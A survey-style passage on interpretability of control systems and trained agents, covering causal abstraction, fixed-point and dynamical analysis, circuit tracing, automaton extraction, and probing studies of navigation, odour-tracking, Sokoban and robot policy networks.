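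Edits can also put a network into states it never normally reaches, where its response may be weak evidence of how it usually works. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that such edits can activate hidden pathways. Good regulation makes this problem worse, because even a swap that uses only values from real runs can create a combination that regulation would have prevented. In the running controller, an action of 7 and a disturbance of 0 are each ordinary, but if an edit combines them, *y* is 7, about six times its typical size. This controller responds in proportion to any error, so the edit does no harm. A trained network that has never been far from its target might respond quite differently, so edits about as large as its normal errors are safer.

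### Can causal role fix what a state represents?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a successful causal abstraction can show what an internal state is about. In their example, the task is to decide whether two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, either both match or both differ. A simple algorithm stores whether the shapes match in one variable and whether the faces match in another, then compares the two.

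Suppose we already know what the inputs and the final answer stand for. The second variable's place between them then makes it represent whether the faces match. It carries this information, the algorithm needs it to answer correctly, and if we set it to "different" when both faces are smiling, the algorithm will answer as if the faces didn't match. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if part of a neural network plays the same causal role, it inherits the same content.

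Whether part of a network counts as playing the role of a variable in an algorithm depends on how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, the task was to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They reached 100 percent interchange accuracy with language models that still had random weights and could not do the task at all. Simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the map does carry some information.

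Sutter and colleagues note that this problem does not arise if the maps are restricted, for instance to linear ones. But networks may not encode everything linearly, and a linear map can also find a variable that the network doesn't store. Suppose the running controller's target *r* is in the same layer as its action *u*. A linear search could then find the combination *r − u*, which equals the disturbance once the controller has settled. This combination also follows the same updating rule as the stored estimate *e*, as long as the target stays constant within each run. Swapping *r − u* between the two runs described earlier sets the action to 3 − 4 = −1, as the algorithm predicts, so the test would wrongly identify the running controller as a system that estimates disturbances.

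In the running controller, *r − u* estimates the disturbance only while the target is constant. If the disturbance is 4 and the target rises from 0 to 3 during a run, the controller that stores an estimate changes its action from −4 to −1 at once, because its estimate is still 4. In the running controller, *r − u* jumps from 4 to 7 although the disturbance has not changed, and the action takes several steps to reach −1, passing through −2.5 and −1.75.

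Geiger and colleagues give a similar answer to Sutter's result. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because the map lets a researcher control the network as the algorithm describes. But they hold that this explains little unless it predicts what the network will do in new cases. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces using the simple algorithm should also solve it with arrows pointing up or down. If the child fails, the internal state represented sameness only within a limited domain, or did not represent it at all. Geiger and colleagues think linear maps may be useful partly because they are more likely to pick out the parts that a network uses in new cases.

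Their causal models contain no loops, so applying their account to a regulator requires unrolling the cyclic system through time, which they mention is possible. For the running controller, *u* at step 0, *y* at step 0 and *u* at step 1 then become separate variables in a chain, and the algorithm predicts that half of a pulse will remain at the next step. That halving depends on the link from *u* to *y*, which lies outside the controller. The algorithm that matches the unrolled system therefore describes the controller and its environment together, and a researcher who searched only the controller's activations would find only one part of it.

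## What can circuit and dynamical analysis find when no single state stands for the variable?

In the running controller, errors halve at every step because the controller and its environment act on each other. Neither would produce this halving alone, and no state inside the controller stands for it. Dynamical analysis explains such behaviour by studying how all the parts of a loop change together. Circuit analysis traces the connections through which the parts of a network influence each other. Neither method has to start from a guess about what an internal state represents.

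### Working out how a loop behaves

The analysis begins with equations for everything that changes, inside and outside the controller. If the disturbance is constant, the running controller and its environment follow

*y(t) = u(t) + d* and *u(t+1) = u(t) − k(y(t) − r)*

The next step is to find the *fixed points*, states that the system stays in once it reaches them. Here *u* stays the same only if *y = r*, so the only fixed point is *u = r − d*. With a disturbance of 4 and a target of 0, the fixed point is *u* = −4.

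To see what happens near the fixed point, let *x* be the distance of *u* from it. Substituting into the controller's rule gives

*x(t+1) = (1 − k) x(t)*

This rule is a straight line. We would approximate a curved rule near the fixed point with the straight line that fits best there, which is called *linearising*. In a system with several variables, the linearised rule is a matrix. Its *eigenvalues* are the factors by which particular patterns of deviation grow or shrink at each step, and the fixed point is stable if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. The running controller with a constant disturbance has a single eigenvalue, 1 − *k*.

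| Gain *k* | Eigenvalue | What happens to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Shrinks by a fifth per step |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 1 | 0 | Vanishes in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | Grows by half and changes sign |

The same method explains why the controller remains stable with an extra delay of two steps but not three. With two steps, the largest eigenvalues have a magnitude of 0.94, so errors oscillate but gradually die away. With three, the magnitude is 1.02, so the oscillations grow.

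When the disturbance fades by 1 percent per step, the loop has two eigenvalues, 0.5 and 0.99. The second comes from the disturbance, so it gives no information about the controller. The loop also has this eigenvalue with the best possible controller, which has an offline model. To find out whether a controller itself contains the 0.99, we have to analyse it alone, with its reading held at zero. The running controller then has an eigenvalue of 1, because its action stays constant, while the best controller has one of 0.99. Dynamical analysis can therefore detect an offline model, but only if it separates the controller from its environment.

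These calculations show how fast the controller corrects errors and when it becomes unstable, whatever *u* represents. They can't determine what *u* represents, because the controller that stores an estimate of the disturbance has the same eigenvalue of 0.5 as the one that stores only its action.

### An agent that tells circles from diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) applies dynamical analysis to a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent moves only sideways and senses objects through seven rays that fan out above it. Each ray feeds one sensory neuron. The sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which also connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. An evolutionary algorithm set the connection strengths and the neurons' speeds. The best agent scored 97 percent on 10,000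 random trials.

The agent first centres the object in its view, then scans back and forth beneath it, and finally settles under a circle or moves away from a diamond. Beer found that the agent relied mainly on the object's width. The circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42, and the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of about 33.

The whole system has 16 variables: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. It has no fixed points, because the object never stops falling. Beer therefore analysed the agent alone, with the object held at a fixed position relative to it. The sensor inputs are then constant, the network settles, and the agent moves sideways at a steady speed. Repeating this for every position of the object gives a map with regions where the agent would centre the object, regions where it would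 move away, and a central region where it would stop. In some places the network can settle in more than one state, so its response also depends on what happened before.

In a real trial the object moves before the network has settled. The neurons lag behind their inputs, so the agent overshoots the object and the centring regions then turn it back, which produces the scanning. A circle eventually enters the central region when the agent has little sideways motion left, and the agent stops beneath it. A diamond is wider, which enlarges the regions where the agent moves away, so the agent leaves before it can settle.

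On this account, the stopping region should meet earlier and earlier scans as an object gets wider, so the agent should start catching some diamonds wider than any it met during evolution. Beer tested this and found that catches increased again at widths of about 48 to 54 and from about 59 upwards, close to the predicted values. Explaining the agent's behaviour by a circle detector would not obviously have led to this surprising prediction.

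Beer also swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments in the fall. The agent's commitment to catching or avoiding came and went until very late in the trial, so there was no clear moment of decision. He found no detectors for circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of interneuron activity represented the object's width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. In his view, their activity mattered because it shaped the agent's movement and its sensitivity to later inputs. He also held that disturbing a neuron could show only that it had a role in the dynamics.

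The agent uses more than its current sensor readings. Beer compared four trials in which the object entered the stopping region, and the agent stopped in only two of them because its internal state and path were different. He argues that internal state of this kind is too common in physical systems to count as representation. That seems right, but it leaves open whether some combination of neurons tracks width in a way the agent uses. A probe for the object's category would be a poor test late in a trial, because by then a caught circle fills the agent's view and an avoided diamond has left it. Probing when the sensor readings are the same for both objects would be better.

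In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark praises the modelling and notes that such behaviour seems, at least on the surface, a good candidate for more traditional explanations. Beer accepts that the task may not demand much representation, because the object is always in view.

In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer studied a task that seems to demand more. The agent has to catch two objects that fall at different speeds, and in 39 percent of random trials the second is out of view when the agent catches the first. Yet the best agent with two interneurons did as well as those with up to 12, and performance dropped only when there were none. One reason may be that an agent often doesn't need to remember where the second object is. If it keeps moving in the same direction after the first catch, it will find the second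 object in 78 percent of the trials where that object was out of view. One agent with four interneurons caught both objects in 97 percent of the trials that such a rule could solve, but in 46 percent of those where it had to turn back. Trials that require turning back are therefore the best place to look for a stored position.

### Describing one agent in two ways

Beer and Paul Williams later analysed an agent that had to compare the sizes of two objects falling one after the other. Beer's *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems* describes the task as catching the second object if the first was larger and avoiding it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the second arrives, so something has to preserve information about its size. That need not be the network, since an agent could in principle record the size in the position it moved to. Beer reports that some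 of the evolved strategies relied heavily on the body and others hardly at all.

Beer and Williams used information theory to trace information about the first object's size through the network. At each moment, they measured how much knowing a neuron's state reduced uncertainty about that size. This showed which neurons still carried the information when the second object appeared. They could then follow how information about the relative size of the two objects emerged.

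They analysed the same agent's dynamics by treating the sensor inputs as fixed at each moment and working out where the network was heading. Early in the second object's fall, the network headed towards the same stable state in every trial. As the object came closer, this stable state split into two, one leading to a catch and the other to avoidance. A change in the number or stability of fixed points is called a *bifurcation*. One neuron carried the most information about relative size when the paths towards catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

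The dynamical analysis follows a path through the network's states in one trial, while the information analysis depends on how a neuron's state varies across many trials. Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and sees no need to choose between them. This is compatible with his earlier doubts about representation, because carrying information is only the loosest sense of "represent". But the information analysis locates states that a later experiment could edit, and it does so more directly than a picture of diverging paths.

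### Fixed points in trained networks

A trained recurrent network may have hundreds of units, so nobody can find its fixed points by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2013) popularised a numerical search. The researcher holds the input constant and writes the network's update as *h(t+1) = F(h(t))*. Starting from states that the network visits in normal use, a computer then adjusts *h* to make

*|F(h) − h|²*

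as small as possible. Where this reaches zero, *h* is a fixed point. Where it is very small but not zero, the state changes so slowly that it may serve as a memory for the length of a task. The researcher then linearises the update around each point and calculates the eigenvalues, as before.

Suppose a single unit's state follows *h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + input)*, where tanh is a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With no input, the unit has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The eigenvalue at 0 is 2, so small deviations from that point grow. At the other two points it is about 0.17, so small deviations soon disappear. If the unit is at 0.96, a single input of −1 moves it to 0.72 and it then returns to 0.96, but a single input of −3 moves it to −0.80 and it then settles at −0.96. The unit therefore stores one bit, and dynamical analysis shows how large an input it takes to change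 that bit.

Holding a regulator network's input constant breaks the feedback loop. If the running controller's reading is held at 0, every value of *u* is a fixed point, but if it is held at 1, there are no fixed points, because *u* falls by 0.5 at every step. The complete loop has exactly one fixed point for each constant disturbance. A search for fixed points inside the network can therefore show that it has a memory, but cannot by itself determine the value at which regulation settles, because that also depends on the environment.

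Fixed points can also reveal similarities between networks whose activations differ. In a 2019 study cited in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025), Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the geometry of activations (how the states are arranged relative to one another) can vary greatly between types of recurrent network trained on the same task. The study also found that these networks often shared the same arrangement of fixed points and transitions between them.

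For example, suppose a second controller stores the cube of its action and takes the cube root before acting. For disturbances of 1, 2 and 4, the running controller's state settles at −1, −2 and −4, while the second controller's settles at −1, −8 and −64. These states are spaced differently, and a linear probe trained on one controller would fail on the other. But both controllers act identically, and in both, a small deviation from any of these settled states halves at every step.

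Newer methods compare dynamics directly from recordings. Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a linear updating rule to the recordings from each network and measures how closely a rotation can turn one rule into the other. In a feedback loop, the recordings also reflect the environment. If one controller has a gain of 0.5 and each unit of its action moves *y* by one, while another has a gain of 0.25 and each unit of its action moves *y* by two, errors halve in both loops. The recordings would look alike even though the controllers respond differently to the same reading. InputDSA, a 2025 extension, is designed to separate a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs. Feeding both controllers the same sequence of readings would also reveal the difference.

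### Tracing the wiring

Circuit analysis can explain where such dynamics come from. In the running controller, a rise of 1 in the reading lowers *u* by 0.5, and a rise of 1 in *u* raises *y* by 1. Multiplying the effects around the loop gives −0.5. The minus sign means that the loop opposes errors, and the 0.5 means that it removes half of the error at each step. If someone reversed the link from *u* to *y*, the product would be +0.5 and errors would grow by half at each step. The network would be unchanged, so an analyst can't tell from the network alone whether a loop corrects errors or amplifies them.

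Beer also analysed the agent's wiring. One interneuron, number 9, drives the agent's scans from left to right. Another, number 12, inhibits number 9 and drives movement the other way. During the final scan under a circle, number 12 becomes active early and stops the movement. Beer predicted that cutting the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the stopping region would make the agent overshoot. The agent did overshoot, and then avoided the circle. Zednik (2011) regards Beer's account as a mechanistic explanation, one that divides a system into parts and shows how their activities produce its behaviour. An analysis of the whole loop can evidently also assign roles to its parts.

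Interpretability researchers usually label a part of a circuit with a feature of the input, such as "round object", and assume that the part means the same thing whenever it is active. A role such as "stops a scan to the right" instead describes an influence on other parts, and it may apply only at certain moments. Interneuron 10 is an extreme case. It is off most of the time, and removing it hardly affected how well the agent avoided diamonds. But the score for catching circles fell from 95 to 89 percent, because the neuron has a small effect at one point in the behaviour. A researcher who labelled parts by what most strongly activates them could easily miss this effect.

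The same wiring could still have a representational explanation, in which interneuron 12 signals that the object is narrow and the agent stops because of this signal. Cutting the connection doesn't rule this out, because the cut would also block the signal's effect. A more informative experiment would be to activate interneuron 12 artificially at several points in the scan while the agent is beneath a diamond. If the neuron represents narrowness, the agent should treat the diamond as a circle at every point. If the neuron only stops movement in one direction, the result should depend on which way the agent is moving. The second outcome seems more likely, because interneuron 12 is also active in earlier scans that do not end in a catch.

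In simple controllers, the wiring alone can show whether a loop stores an estimate or an action, even when both accounts fit the dynamics equally well. The two loops here have the same eigenvalue, but the target *r* reaches the action by different paths. In the controller that stores an estimate *e*, the target connects directly to the action, which is *r − e*. In the running controller, which stores the action *u*, the target affects the action only by gradually changing *u*.

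Sometimes part of the explanation is outside the network. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, imagines a soft-bodied "tetrapus" that can squeeze through any hole wider than its beak. Its tentacles are as thick as its beak. When a tentacle reaches far enough through a hole to bend on the other side, the bending triggers the animal to pull its body through. A complete trace of its nervous system would show only this link from bending to pulling. The animal may seem to know that it will fit because the tentacle's thickness serves as the comparison between the hole and the beak.

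Weinstein also formally defines when a system divides into two coupled parts, and proves that a system can divide this way over one step without doing so over two. For example, a researcher who recorded the running controller only at every second step would see it lower its action by 0.75 of the reading, because the second correction depends on how the first one changed *y*. If each unit of action moved *y* by two, the same controller would appear to lower its action by only 0.5 of the reading. The measured response would depend on the environment as well as the network, so recordings should be at least as frequent as the network's own updates.

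### Recovering discrete states from continuous activity

Dynamical analysis sometimes does find representations. A network with continuous activations may work like a *finite automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Van Rossem and Saxe trained recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. An automaton needs only two states for this task, switching between them when it reads a one and staying in the same state when it reads a zero.

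An automaton was extracted from a network by treating the activation after each string as a state, feeding in another symbol to find the next state, and reading the output at each state. If two strings lead to the same activation, the network will respond identically to anything that follows, so both strings are assigned to the same state. The procedure is complete once every transition leads to a state already found.

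In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 100 recurrent units on all strings of up to 10 symbols and extracted an automaton from it throughout training. At first the automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a branching tree with a separate state for each training string, which fit the data but gave no rule for longer strings. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until their number was finite, and the network then became accurate on strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

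They argue that states merge because the network's outputs change smoothly with its activations. If two strings require the same outputs and the network already produces them for one, moving the other's activation closer to that one's is an easy way to reduce the error. Their theory predicts that two states will merge only if they require the same output after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. The theory also requires enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long strings, so some redundant states for short strings can remain.

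The result resembles the repaired good regulator theorem, in which the shortest notes distinguish only between histories that call for different responses. Here training removed distinctions between histories without any explicit limit on storage. The remaining state carries information that the latest symbol lacks, and every later answer depends on it, so there is a good case that the network stores whether the count is even or odd.

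Extraction has also worked on an agent that acts. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved small networks to control an agent that had to open its mouth for edible food, and the smell that predicted edible food changed without warning. They recorded the state of a three-neuron network at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. The states fell into clusters, and the transitions between clusters formed an automaton with two cycles, one for each pairing of smell and food. But they cautioned that this automaton summarised the network's normal operation and was not equivalent to its dynamics. An unusually long smell, for instance, could leave the network in a state between the clusters, where the automaton makes no prediction.

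For many regulators, an automaton would add little. The state of the controller in our running example depends on the sum of its past readings, and any difference in that sum changes its next action, so histories with different sums can never be merged into one state. We could force a finite automaton by rounding *u* to the nearest tenth, which would give 401 states between −20 and 20, but its long transition table would only restate the rule for subtracting half of each reading.

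## What has been found in networks trained to act?

The agents Beer analysed had only a few neurons, and an evolutionary algorithm set their connections. Most networks that act today are larger and are trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a network tries actions and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. A probe's score doesn't show whether the variable decoded from such an agent is the one it regulates, an estimate that helps it regulate, a disturbance, or the agent's own action.

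### Beliefs about a hidden state

An agent that senses only part of its environment can do no better than to act on its *belief*, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done. This kind of belief follows from the rules of probability, whereas the belief maps of Virgo and colleagues depend on an observer's interpretation. After the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, its belief *b* becomes

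*b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)*

where the sum runs over all the old states *s*, and the sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The sum predicts where the action leads, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the new observation.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) examined whether recurrent networks come to track this belief without being trained to. They trained five types of network to predict the future reward from each action. In one task, the agent learns at the start which side a treasure is on, walks down a corridor 50 or 100 squares long, and has to turn toward the treasure at the end. In another, it climbs a mountain using only a noisy reading of its altitude, and in a harder version it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing.

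The researchers then estimated the mutual information between each network's hidden state and the correct belief. It rose with the reward during training. The correlation between the two was 0.82 in the 50-square maze and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other tasks. In that maze, no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of 6.67 bits (log₂ 102) for the maze's 102 equally likely states.

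Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted randomly and were irrelevant to the task, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, mutual information with the beliefs about these variables fell, while it rose for the relevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables in the maze, it was still higher for the irrelevant ones at the end of training, because there was much more to know about them. A researcher who examined only the trained network could have wrongly concluded that the irrelevant variables mattered more for the task.

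Mutual information measures every kind of dependence, so it doesn't show what form the information takes or whether the agent acts on it. Only 1 of the 6.67 bits in the maze concerns the treasure's side. The rest concerns the agent's position in the corridor, which the agent may not need for choosing actions if it can see the junction when it arrives. It does need its position to predict reward, because a treasure worth 4 has a discounted value of 3.27 from ten steps away and 1.78 from forty. Much of the information may therefore help the agent predict reward, which it was trained to do, rather than choose actions.

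A network that counted its steps would also score well, since an agent that walks straight down the corridor moves one square per step. Lambrechts and colleagues also repeated the measurement with partly or wholly random actions, which break the link between time and position. Mutual information was lower when the actions were noisier, but it still rose during training, which is evidence against step counting. They did not edit the hidden states, so the link between mutual information and performance remains a correlation. Nayebi later proved that capable agents need something like a memory of beliefs, which gives a reason to expect similar results in other tasks.

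### Maps in agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained recurrent agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision or touch. At each step they received the coordinates of the goal and their own position and heading, all relative to the starting point. The distance to the goal, which the agent must bring to zero, can be calculated from these current inputs, so decoding it would show nothing about memory. The inputs give no direct information about the walls.

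The agents reached the goal in 95.1 percent of trials in houses they had never visited. That doesn't prove they had a map, because a simple insect-inspired rule, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits, succeeded every time when the researchers specified which way to turn at each wall. The rule's routes were less direct than the agents' routes, scoring 46 versus 62.9 on a scale where 100 is the shortest possible path.

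Wijmans and colleagues tested how much the agents relied on memory by rebuilding the hidden state from only the most recent readings. With a single reading the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until they had about 1,000. Agents trained from the start with a memory of 256 readings also performed worse than the originals, which had trained with unlimited memory. This suggests that the sudden cut in memory was not the only reason the original agents did worse with fewer readings.

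A linear probe on the agent's hidden state detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ten of the 3,072 units were enough for 96 percent. A wall that blocks the agent disturbs its movement, so the probe recovered a disturbance that no sensor reports. However, detecting a collision takes very little memory. If the agent tried to move forward 25 centimetres and its position barely changed, it must have hit something. A stricter baseline than guessing would be a probe given only the last two sensor readings and the action between them.

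The evidence for a map is stronger. The researchers trained a separate network to draw the free space near an agent's path from the agent's final hidden state. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true free space by the total area the two covered. The average was 32.5 percent for trained agents and 12.5 percent for an untrained network. To make the comparison fair in a feedback loop, they moved the untrained network along the trained agent's path so that both received the same readings.

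Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it on the same journey. The second agent's path score was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first, because it cut out detours. Agents given an empty memory or one from an untrained network scored 13 points lower than the second agent, so the contents of the memory account for 13 of the 22 points gained. The memory was just as useful for the return journey.

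The transplant shows that the memory contains information about routes in a form that another trained network can use. It doesn't show that the original agent steered by a map, since that agent never made a second trip. One could test this by editing the memory so that the decoded map gains a wall, then checking whether the agent goes around it.

Agents with a depth camera were about as successful, but Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence that these agents' memories contained maps. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. If so, giving an agent better sensors can remove the stored estimate without making its behaviour worse. However, a failed probe only weakly supports this.

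### Following an odour upwind

A flying insect tracking a smell receives it in scattered puffs, and the wind may change direction. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained 14 recurrent networks of 64 units each to find the source of an odour plume under these conditions, and analysed the best five. The agents sensed only the odour concentration where they were and the wind relative to their own bodies.

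The researchers found signs of four variables in the network's activity: the direction the agent was facing, the time since it last met the plume, and running averages of the odour concentration and of how often it met the odour. Linear fits between the activity and these averages had a mean *R²* of 0.91 for concentration and 0.59 for encounters. The researchers chose the averaging windows that gave the best fit, about 0.3 and 1.9 seconds. The 0.91 would be more informative if compared with the score of an untrained network that received the same readings.

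As a baseline, Singh and colleagues used a classifier to predict the agents' actions from the current sensor reading alone. Its accuracy was 49 to 74 percent, depending on the agent, and rose to between 67 and 84 percent when it was also given the four variables. This shows that the actions depend on the past. But the classifier was given the variables' true values, not the values encoded in the network's activity, so the result can't show that this activity drives the actions.

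The researchers also trained networks without recurrence, which received the last 2 to 12 readings as input. The recurrent networks did better in every wind condition, especially the hardest ones. Singh and colleagues think that reflexes and half a second of memory may be enough when the wind is constant, but that a changing wind requires more. How much an agent has to store therefore depends on both the variable it regulates and the disturbances it faces.

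A change in the wind also helps show which variable the agents regulate. They might steer relative to the wind or to the centreline of the plume, which point in the same direction until the wind turns. After the wind turned by 45 degrees, the agents' courses stayed mostly in line with the plume and about 45 degrees away from the wind. Some of this alignment may be due to a lack of response, since agents well inside the plume kept going until they reached its edge.

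The researchers looked for four variables in the activity, and the direction of the centreline was not one of them. The agents may not represent this direction at all. They often skimmed along the edge of the plume, turning in and out of it, which would keep them in line with the plume without any internal record of its direction.

### Plans in Sokoban

Some of the best evidence that a trained agent uses what a probe decodes comes from Sokoban, although the game has no variable to hold steady against disturbances. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve.

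Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent agent that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per layer for each square, and it runs three rounds of computation before every move. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, if ever. Probes given only the square's 32 numbers did far better than probes given the visible board.

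The variable here is the agent's own future action and its effect on the boxes. The board is fully visible, so a network without memory could in principle recompute its plan at every step and give the same probe result. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory. The comparison with the visible board shows that the agent has done computation that a simple probe can't do, but not that it has stored the result.

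When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately with each round of computation. The board didn't change during those steps, so the improvement came from the agent's own processing.

The researchers then edited the plan in 200 levels designed so that the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the start of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved 98.8 percent of the levels by the long route, compared with 27.8 percent when they used random vectors of similar size. In a similar test of the route for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. When they edited the first layer, the difference in the box test was smaller, at 56.2 and 31.5 percent.

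These edits changed a whole sequence of moves in the specific way expected from the decoded content, and the agent still completed the puzzle. However, the researchers reapplied the "never" vectors at every step, so the agent had little chance to detect the short route again and correct its plan. A single edit would show how quickly the agent replans, just as a single pulse shows how quickly the running controller corrects an error.

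*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a similar network depends on stored plans. The network's memory has 96 channels, each covering the whole board. The researchers inspected them and identified 59 that represent future paths, such as "a box on this square will move right". They then deleted what these channels carried over from the previous step, though the network could still recompute their values from the observation and the other channels. The share of puzzles solved dropped by 57.6 percent. It dropped by 10.5 percent when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 percent when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. The agent therefore relies on its stored plan even though it can see the whole board.

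Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the agent's next action. Editing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 percent of cases, slightly more often than edits based on probes (82.5 percent). For the agent's own movements, channel edits worked in 53.2 percent of cases and probe-based edits in 20.7 percent. Editing the channels that pass the chosen action to the output worked most often, in 99.7 percent of cases, but an edit so close to the output is almost bound to work and reveals the least about what the network represents.

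The network's weights, which ordinary probes don't read, also contain part of a model of the game. Some of these weights extend a path from one square to the next in the direction of a move, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Signals from walls stop the path. After the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

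The table compares what the probes decoded in these recurrent agents.

| Agent and decoded variable | Role of the variable | Would a memoryless policy give the same result? | Intervention on the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze and mountain agents: belief about the state | Estimate | No | None |
| Blind navigators: collisions | Disturbance | No, but one step of memory is enough | None |
| Blind navigators: free space | Estimate | No | Memory copied into another agent |
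| Plume trackers: recent odour | Record of past readings | Partly, since the average includes the latest reading | None |
| Sokoban agent: future moves | Action | Yes, in principle | Edits changed the route as predicted |

None of these probes mainly targeted the variable that the agent regulates. An agent usually has a sensor for that variable, as the blind navigators did for their distance from the goal, so finding it in the activations would not be surprising. The variables worth decoding are those that the agent needs but can't currently sense.

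### Controllers without memory

Many controllers for simulated robots take the body's current posture and motion as input, output forces for the joints, and carry nothing over from one step to the next. Any variable that a probe finds in such a network is therefore a function of the current input.

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) examines a network trained to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It reports that the network "internally acquires a quasi-periodic phase structure", meaning that similar postures and movements recur in a fixed order. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) looks for such phases in several simulated bodies.

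A network without memory can't store the order of the phases. Each posture leads to an action, which produces the next posture, so the rhythm comes from the body and the controller together. If someone placed the runner mid-stride, the network would immediately act as it always does in that posture. A probe might still decode the phase perfectly. Freezing the input would reveal the lack of memory, because the network's output would stop changing, whereas a network with its own internal rhythm would keep producing steps.

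*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) compared controllers with and without memory on the same tasks. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the robot's state, to predict the neuron's activity. Each route through a tree describes a situation, such as a pendulum swinging quickly to one side. The researchers then measured how much more information about each situation the most informative neuron carried than any other neuron.

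On the pendulum tasks, fully connected networks without memory scored 0.30, compared with 0.28 for GRUs and 0.23 for LSTMs, two common recurrent designs. On walking tasks, the scores were 0.18, 0.18 and 0.15, respectively. Neurons can therefore match situations in the world just as closely in a network without memory as in one with it.

The pendulum's angle is a regulated variable in the ordinary sense, so this is one of the few cases in which researchers have looked for such a variable in a network's activity. But in the networks without memory, Wang and colleagues examined the last layer before the output. A neuron there that changes as the pendulum passes the vertical may represent the angle, or may just reverse the push.

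### Robots that follow written instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that relatively little work had examined the insides of robotics networks, but several studies appeared in 2026. One of these, *Progress Probes P^2*, fits linear probes to the activations of the robot model π0.5 to monitor it while it works.

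That study describes the robot's policy as a function of the current image, the robot's joint readings, and the instruction. If the image already shows the variable the monitor is meant to track, a successful probe isn't evidence that the policy stores an estimate of it. The monitor might still be useful, since it would save the operator from building a separate system to interpret the image.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that most probing of these models is too limited. A *static* probe recovers the current value of a quantity, such as the height of an object. To act well, a robot also needs information about how a particular movement would change that quantity. They therefore propose *action-conditioned* probes, which predict the future value from the activations and a candidate series of actions.

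The driving example shows the difference. Suppose the network's internal state contains the car's distance from the middle of the lane, *p*, and its sideways speed, *v*. If the steering gives the car a constant sideways acceleration *a*, then after *H* seconds its distance will be

*p + Hv + ½aH²*

A static probe for the distance uses only *p*. The action-conditioned probe gives *p* a weight of 1 and *v* a weight of *H*, and adds a term that depends on the action. If the car is 0.2 metres to the right and sliding left at 0.5 metres per second, the probe predicts that it will be 0.3 metres to the left after one second without steering. If steering accelerates the car to the right at 1 metre per second squared, the probe predicts that it will be 0.2 metres to the right.

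Jeong and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, there is always some internal state from which linear probes of this kind can predict several quantities to any desired accuracy. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such a state. They also tested a trained robot model, OpenVLA-OFT, and report that linear probes and linear edits remained competitive with much more flexible methods.

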